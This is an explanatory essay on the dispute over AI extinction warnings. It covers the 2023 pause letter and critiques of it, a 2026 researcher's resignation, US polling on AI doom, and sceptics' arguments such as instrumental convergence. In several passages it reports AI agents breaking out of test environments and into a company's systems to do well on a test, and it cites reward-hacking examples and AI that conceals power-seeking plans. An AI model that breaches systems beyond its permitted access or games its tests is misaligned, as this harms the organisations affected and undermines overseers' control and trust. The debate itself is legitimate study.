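# Doubts about AI risk warnings and the case for regulating present harms first

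## What is in dispute and how the dispute began

Since 2023 many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Many other researchers, along with lawyers, campaigners and journalists, doubt the warning or think it distracts from the harm AI systems are doing now. The disagreement extends to law. If extinction is a serious possibility, legislatures may need to restrain AI companies before a disaster happens. The same effort might do more good for people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a welfare payment if extinction is impossible or very unlikely.

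### Harms and risks

A *present harm* is damage that AI systems in use have already caused to identifiable people or groups. In a well-known case, recounted by Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the Dutch tax authority used AI systems to draw up risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud based on these profiles, and demanded large repayments, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue cited by Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, lists more than 1,000 instances in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

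*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack with AI-written malware that shut down a country's banks would qualify. But writers differ on how large the harm must be. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can still recover. One of their own examples, a crippled national financial system, would affect fewer people than that in most countries.

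*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A dictatorship that AI surveillance had made impossible to remove would count as the second, even if nobody died. People who give existential risk special weight usually point to its finality. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but humanity would have no chance to learn from an existential catastrophe and prevent the next one.

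*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' instructions in ways they cannot promptly stop. It can happen at any scale. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most fears of extinction assume a far larger loss of control. But a person could also do enormous damage with a system that follows instructions, for example by designing a pathogen with it.

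A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is, so a rule that names a particular model or a fixed level of ability will quickly become outdated.

### Kinds of rule

Lawmakers have two choices to make about any rule on AI: when it takes effect, and what it applies to.

A duty before release requires a developer to take steps such as testing a system, opening it to an outside auditor or obtaining a licence before the public gets it. Under liability after harm, a court orders the company to pay once someone has been hurt, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care earlier. A regulator who writes a duty in advance has to guess which harms are worth testing for, whereas a court can look at what happened. But liability deters less as the possible damage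 grows, because no company could pay for a catastrophe beyond its total worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. This makes *precautionary regulation* appealing, meaning rules that a legislature imposes before anyone has shown that a harm occurs, because waiting for proof could be too late.

The other choice is whether to regulate uses or models. *Use-based regulation* covers what people do with AI, such as hiring or policing. A law that makes employers check their hiring software for racial bias applies to a crude scoring formula as much as to a frontier model. Rules on models apply to the developer, whatever customers later do with the product. Brauner and Chan propose a rule that applies even earlier in development, under which governments would monitor who is using large amounts of computing power and for what purpose.

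Each approach leaves a gap. The Dutch risk profiles did not come from a frontier model, so a law on frontier models would not have helped those families. A law on hiring and policing does not cover a model that does damage during testing, before anyone has put it to use. The two choices also combine freely. For example, requiring hiring software to pass a bias check before sale both imposes a duty before release and regulates a use.

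### From the pause letter to a resignation

The public dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one. It also called for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk.

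The letter's footnotes cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The title likens language models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without understanding their meaning. The four criticised the letter in a reply published on 31 March on the site of DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and said it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, large volumes of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that the people who build these systems should be held accountable, and that talk of machine minds obscures their responsibility. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their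 research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege "that some of us don't have".

The complaint was partly fair, since the letter does not mention workers or stolen data. But it does mention propaganda and job losses, and its demands for watermarks and liability would apply to present harms, as the four acknowledged about watermarks. The two sides also did not divide neatly over what kinds of rules they wanted. DAIR wanted a rule on models that would have developers document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

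On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined him. The statement was also signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the laboratories that the March letter had called on to stop. It did not call for any specific action, such as a pause, an audit or a regulator.

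Later objections resembled DAIR's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, also from May 2023, argued that attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom the technology affects today. In June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* took the same position, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*; Huw Price, a philosopher, had signed the pause letter. *Nature and the Machines* mainly argues that an influential journal that tells people to ignore a danger should consider what happens if it is wrong, and that *Nature* had not done so.

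Heads of government had taken up the subject by November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. By the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis had moved to investment and competition. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

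The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, that neither was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who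 leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes Coxon as saying that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his posts as a way of talking up the company's value. In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win would do later. This is a good deal milder than the charge in his posts. His resignation is fair evidence that some people inside the laboratories are afraid, but it does not settle whether their fear is justified.

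A sceptical essay in Prospect pointed out that nothing in the posts was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. The essay suggested that Coxon may have been a last straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing, and faulted the press for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. Recent events had probably added to the unease. Only weeks earlier, The Times of Israel noted, Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems.

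### Real, near, and a matter for law

Much of the dispute over AI risk conflates three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the danger is real, whether it is near, and what the law should do about it.

Coxon and Hubinger believe the danger is real, but both said that current models do not threaten extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon told CNN that the worst present systems could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. He is alarmed because he expects AI systems to soon improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Someone could accept everything he says about such systems and still think they will arrive in fifty years or never.

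Timing is also the main issue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which fast.ai, a research and teaching group, published on its site in reply to the extinction statement. It argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that in May 2023 the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were obviously urgent. It adds that the company leaders who signed the statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. One weakness in this argument is that a distant danger can call for early work if the work itself is slow. Brauner and Chan argue that this applies to AI, because even twenty years is little time to build the international institutions it would require.

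Opinions about law vary just as much. DAIR's researchers regard the extinction scenario as fantasy, and they want binding rules on AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models are unreliable and far from human intelligence, signed the pause letter. Conversely, a person could think extinction quite likely but oppose a national pause because developers in other countries would carry on. Coxon described similar reasoning at Anthropic, whose staff, he said, understand the stakes and race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* describes a field of deeply divided factions, some alarmed by far-future dangers or by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and others motivated by business revenue.

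Four positions recur in the debate. Sceptics hold that today's AI is nowhere near able to threaten humanity, and that the warnings exaggerate what it can do and how fast it is improving. A second group wants the law to begin with harms that can already be documented. Defenders of precaution grant that the sceptics may be right but want legislatures to act anyway, arguing that ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than guarding against an unreal one. A fourth group, including Brauner and Chan, rejects the choice between present and future harms, arguing that both have common causes and that many of the same rules would reduce both.

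## How much of the public doubts the warnings

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and human extinction several times in the five weeks after Coxon's resignation. The headline share of adults who seemed to take the danger seriously was 33, 63 or 73 per cent depending on the poll, mostly because the pollsters worded their questions differently and added different answers together.

Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said this was "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, for a total of 63 per cent.

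The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all.

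ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. They asked people to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Thirty-three per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH republished as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent), many jobs disappearing (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent).

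### Why the figures run from 33 to 73 per cent

The Politico and ABC polls each have a margin of error of about two points, so sampling error cannot explain a 40-point gap. The table lists the strong answers separately from the milder ones.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Strong answers | Milder answers | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high | Not separated | 67% | The Pulse of NH |
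| Politico/Public First | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% almost certain or significant | 26% moderate | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned | 27%, of whom 25 points were unconcerned | Quinnipiac University |

The strong answers are close together, at 33, 37 and 38 per cent, so somewhat more than a third of American adults seem to hold the fear firmly. The headline figures of 63 and 73 per cent include people who chose a middle option, while the headline figure of 33 per cent excludes them. The Czech article *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz), which draws on the Washington Post's coverage, describes the answers about jobs and hacking as "high or very high" risk. If the ABC figure for extinction also combines two answers, it is even more comparable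 to Politico's 37 per cent.

Quinnipiac's question was also about concern, whereas the questions in the other two polls were about the size of a risk. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent might well be somewhat concerned about it, just as people worry about house fires they do not expect to have. The words "future" and "could potentially" make it even easier to agree, since they set no date and require only that the outcome be possible.

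The three polls give only a rough idea of how many people doubt the warnings, because none of their questions was about whether the warnings are true. Quinnipiac's 25 per cent is the clearest measure, although some of those people may accept the danger but not worry about things they cannot control. Politico's 37 per cent is probably an upper limit, because it includes everyone who did not see at least a moderate risk, even those with no opinion. ABC's 67 per cent does not measure doubt, since it would include someone who thought the risk of extinction was moderate. On these figures, somewhere between a quarter and just over a third of American adults doubt that AI seriously threatens humanity, though only about one in ten are completely unworried.

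Even these numbers may understate doubt, because naming a danger makes people more likely to express concern about it. In an earlier YouGov survey, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any mention of possible causes. Concern about several particular causes, including AI, was higher, even though YouGov used a screening question to remove people who thought the cause implausible. These results are hard to reconcile, since anyone worried that AI will end humanity must also be worried that humanity will end. They suggest that some of the concern in these polls forms while people are answering them.

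Doubt follows party lines only loosely. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and fewer Republicans (24 per cent) than Democrats (40 per cent) told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. But Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, also found that views of AI did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

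Given this link with jobs, some people who tell pollsters that AI will destroy humanity may mainly be expressing dislike of it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interprets the Politico figures in roughly this way, as a sign of how deep hostility to AI goes. It adds that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. For the same reason, the number of people who doubt the danger is no evidence that it is imaginary.

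### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

Many Americans distrust AI companies, which is different from doubting the danger. In the September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none at all. Since 73 per cent of the same sample were concerned about AI's effect on human survival, at least 47 per cent were both distrustful and concerned.

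Distrust of AI company leaders can lead people to discount warnings of extinction, if they think the leaders exaggerate the power of their products, or to be more afraid, if they think the leaders are reckless. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn of humanity's destruction genuinely believe it, though this doesn't mean those respondents think the warnings are correct. Only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, as critics of the industry have argued since 2023.

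Other polls suggest that people mostly distrust the companies' motives and carefulness. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to "give themselves more power", and the same share said to replace human workers. Large majorities also credited the companies with good aims, such as scientific and medical advances (71 per cent). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). People who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to give that answer.

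### Fear of misuse and fear of AI acting alone

Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. When CBS asked about the two fears separately, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

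The 52 per cent said which danger worried them more, so they can't be counted as doubters. Many may be nearly as worried about the other danger, and misuse can also be catastrophic. Only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said that neither danger would harm humanity, but they had to volunteer that answer, so the true share is probably larger.

The distinction still affects which laws people want. Someone who mainly fears misuse might be content with rules on who may use a powerful model and for what, while someone who fears loss of control would want rules on how developers build and test it. Politico's question and ABC's question about hacking each cover both fears. A criminal might direct an AI system to break into a bank, or the system might break in without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Public alarm about AI in general therefore doesn't show support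 for the particular scenario that Coxon described.

### Earlier polls and other countries

Fear of extinction was common well before 2026. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, had YouGov poll 1,001 people. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten human existence. Quinnipiac found almost the same proportion three years later with a similarly loose question. The institute had a view to promote, and believing that something could happen is not the same as being concerned about it. Still, the two polls show little sign that doubters have become fewer, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

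General unease about AI has grown slowly. Lange and Rozen (2026) report in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* that 73 per cent of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68 per cent in 2023. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

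The events of September 2026 made little difference to these broader attitudes, which many people had already formed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

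Americans were already gloomy about AI by 2025. *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (2025), an article in The American Prospect, quotes polling released that April by the Pew Research Center, in which only 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The article argues for a political campaign against the industry, so its choice of polls may be slanted, but it also cites a Quinnipiac finding that views differed by income. People in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do them more good than harm by three to one, while those in households earning less than $50,000 expected more harm than good by two to one.

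*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and optimists were more often men and better off. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. That gap is much narrower than the 74 to 24 per cent split Quinnipiac found on trust in AI leaders, though the questions differ and the American poll came more than a year later.

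### How many want AI to slow down

Far more people want slower or safer AI development than firmly expect AI to destroy humanity. The size of the majority that wants slower or safer development depends heavily on the answer choices a poll offers.

Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose a pause, 31 per cent chose to continue, and 22 per cent were undecided. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 per cent to 28, and Trump voters by only 44 to 40. Sixteen per cent of Trump voters and 13 per cent of Harris voters were undecided, so the share must have been much higher among people who voted for neither.

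Support for a halt was lower when Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS found that very few people thought AI should stop completely, partly because most believed the United States must develop it faster than China. The three results are compatible. Most people want AI development to slow down, and some choose a pause when a poll offers no moderate option.

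The question in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was milder still, and 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13 per cent called it a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Seventy-three per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. In October, 64 per cent of adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the speed was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The result in 2023 was similar, with 72 per cent of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's sample preferring to slow down and 8 per cent to speed up.

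Even people who doubt the danger often support rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while a quarter were unconcerned about AI's threat to human survival. These shares add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of respondents must belong to both groups. More than two in five of the unconcerned therefore support the standards, and the real proportion could be much higher. They may have present harms in mind, or they may think that someone else should check a powerful product before trusting the company that sells it. In either case, legislators cannot assume that a person who doubts the extinction risk opposes regulation.

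### Concern and priority

Asking people about their political priorities is a harder test of their concern than asking whether AI is a grave danger, because they have to rank AI against everything else they care about.

Jain carried out such a test for The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, with 3,008 registered voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, so most of the voters who put AI in their top two must have had reasons other than thinking extinction likely. Rounding matters with numbers this small, but it cannot explain the gap between 27 and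 2 per cent. The poll preceded Coxon's resignation.

The voters may not have meant what they said about extinction, may have expected it to happen long after the next election, or may have thought that no politician could prevent it. AI also ranked low on the list of problems in the five-country survey, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly and scores each message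 relative to the others.

Messages about jobs scored best on average. Those about children came next and were the most consistent, since all three did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist who made a user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. Without that message the theme would have scored about zero, because people chose its other two messages as best almost as often as they chose them as worst.

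The paper says that public concern rises when campaigners talk about harms close to people's lives. The message test cannot show whether or how much concern rises, because it did not measure concern before and after people read a message. It ranks the messages against one another, so a message can finish last even if most people find it persuasive. The test also did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Nor does it show whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. That would require comparing people who had read such warnings with people who had not.

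Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the study, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to press politicians to regulate AI. They also believe that the risk of extinction is real. They are therefore unlikely to have rigged the test against their own cause, but they do have an interest in showing that the campaign they recommend would work.

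The result from Trippenbach and colleagues fits the other polls better as evidence of what people prioritize than as evidence that they doubt the warnings. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. That poll let people endorse both aims. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose, far more chose jobs. Yet even that preference may not produce much political pressure. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI rarely thought of it as something to take up with a politician, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

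## The case that today's AI is far from catastrophic danger

Sceptics make five main arguments: current models are too unreliable to be a serious threat, intelligence does not bring unlimited power, killing everyone would be physically very hard, people would have many chances to intervene, and AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. A related philosophical objection is that nobody has shown that capable AI systems would try to seize power. Even Coxon and Hubinger agree that current models do not threaten extinction, so it matters whether each argument also applies to the next models.

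### Unreliable models

To take control from humanity, an AI system would have to carry out a long plan in the real world, hide it from people and recover from setbacks. Current models make too many mistakes to do this and lack some of the necessary abilities. Gary Marcus defended this view in his September 2026 essay *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that models trained mainly on text lack a working picture of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan.

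High test scores do not refute this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has warned that a model can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve easily. The score is a poor guide to whether a model could prepare a legal filing, a task with no single correct answer.

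Small error rates also compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. But a system that notices and repairs its mistakes does far better, and thousands of copies can attempt the same task.

Several earlier versions of the argument have failed. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, describes email exchanges in which Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls one blunder, that models of the time could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added a third. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes,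 and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 solved the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was claiming that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

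These failed predictions are a reason to doubt that any particular mistake will last, but they don't show that models have become reliable enough to carry out a takeover. That would require much more than solving hard problems one at a time.

A better reply is that AI systems can be dangerous because they are unreliable. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say a rogue superintelligence (an AI system better than people at almost every mental task) is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. Yet they warn that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance by behaving unexpectedly in an automated nuclear weapons system, and that flawed AI is more likely to cause such a disaster than superintelligent AI. On this view, even if Marcus is right about the models, there is still reason to fear the systems people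 might connect them to.

Sceptics interpret the incidents of 2026 in a similar way. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) blames the cases of rogue AI agents mainly on poor oversight and engineering, which companies can fix with better-isolated test environments and constant monitoring. It adds that hackers who used AI relied on faster or more sophisticated versions of familiar methods. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents had mysterious new powers, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since a more capable system could exploit the same kinds of carelessness.

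### Intelligence and power

Pinker objects mainly to the idea of intelligence that the warnings rely on. In September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist who had co-written the forecast "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and made his case there instead.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks of any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He adds that it can know about the world only what observation and experiment have revealed. If he is right on both points, a system could become far better at reasoning without gaining power over everything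 else.

Alexander starts his reply with the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and he sees no reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. A study of AI models by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

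Alexander illustrates the point with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be bigger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but not taller. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Alexander thinks "more intelligent" is similarly vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. Current models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually be better even at the tasks they are worst at now.

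This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence cannot be compared across different kinds of mind, but it does less to show that intelligence brings power. Test scores can rise together without any of them measuring the ability to run a factory or win a war. Learning is also hard to speed up when it depends on events outside the computer. A superintelligence that designed a drug would still have to wait to see how it affected patients. Returns to intelligence may also diminish, a possibility Hanania and Pinker discuss by email in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Alexander concedes that progress will level off at some point but says nobody has a compelling argument for where, which leaves open whether that will be near human ability or far above it.

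IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the open letter, says Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. But he objects to scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that kills humanity to get raw material for paperclips, because he thinks they rest on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate.

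In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a rejoinder published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) quotes a passage from "AI 2027" in which a superintelligence releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, the year the forecasters had thought most likely, was only six weeks away. This last point is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes dates the extinction to mid-2030, and he grants that the forecasters' median dates were later than 2027.

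### Whether capable systems would seek power

Melanie Mitchell also doubts that a superintelligence would be hostile. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 El País interview in which she said she did not believe such a system would fail to care about human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. She did not explain why it would care, and a system could understand what people value and still pursue something else.

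Steven Pinker complained in remarks published by Marginal Revolution (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023) that the case for AI doom adds one dubious assumption to another. The philosopher David Thorstad examines one of these assumptions in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He starts from a well-known argument by Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that companies and governments will have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also holds that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look useful. He argues that some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this will continue until humanity has lost all control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

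Why would they seek power? The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer and an agent that wants to make paperclips would both benefit from money, computing power and not being switched off. Thorstad argues that this idea combines three claims of very different strength:

- *Goal realisation*: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
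- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only catastrophic goal pursuit, which does not follow from the other two claims, supports the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Very few people seek permanent control of the world, even though most seek some power.

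Defenders of the argument reply that AI agents may lack such scruples, because training often produces the wrong goals. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and a slightly wrong goal is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that an agent that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. Someone still has to show why a much more capable system would care so little about human disempowerment that it would be willing to cause it.

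To support the claim that language models are different, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because he accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would have reason to hide its plans, and so would give the same answer. Models' actions are better evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were looking for ways to do well on a test. That is closer to robbing a bank than Thorstad's argument would suggest, though still very far from seeking control of the world.

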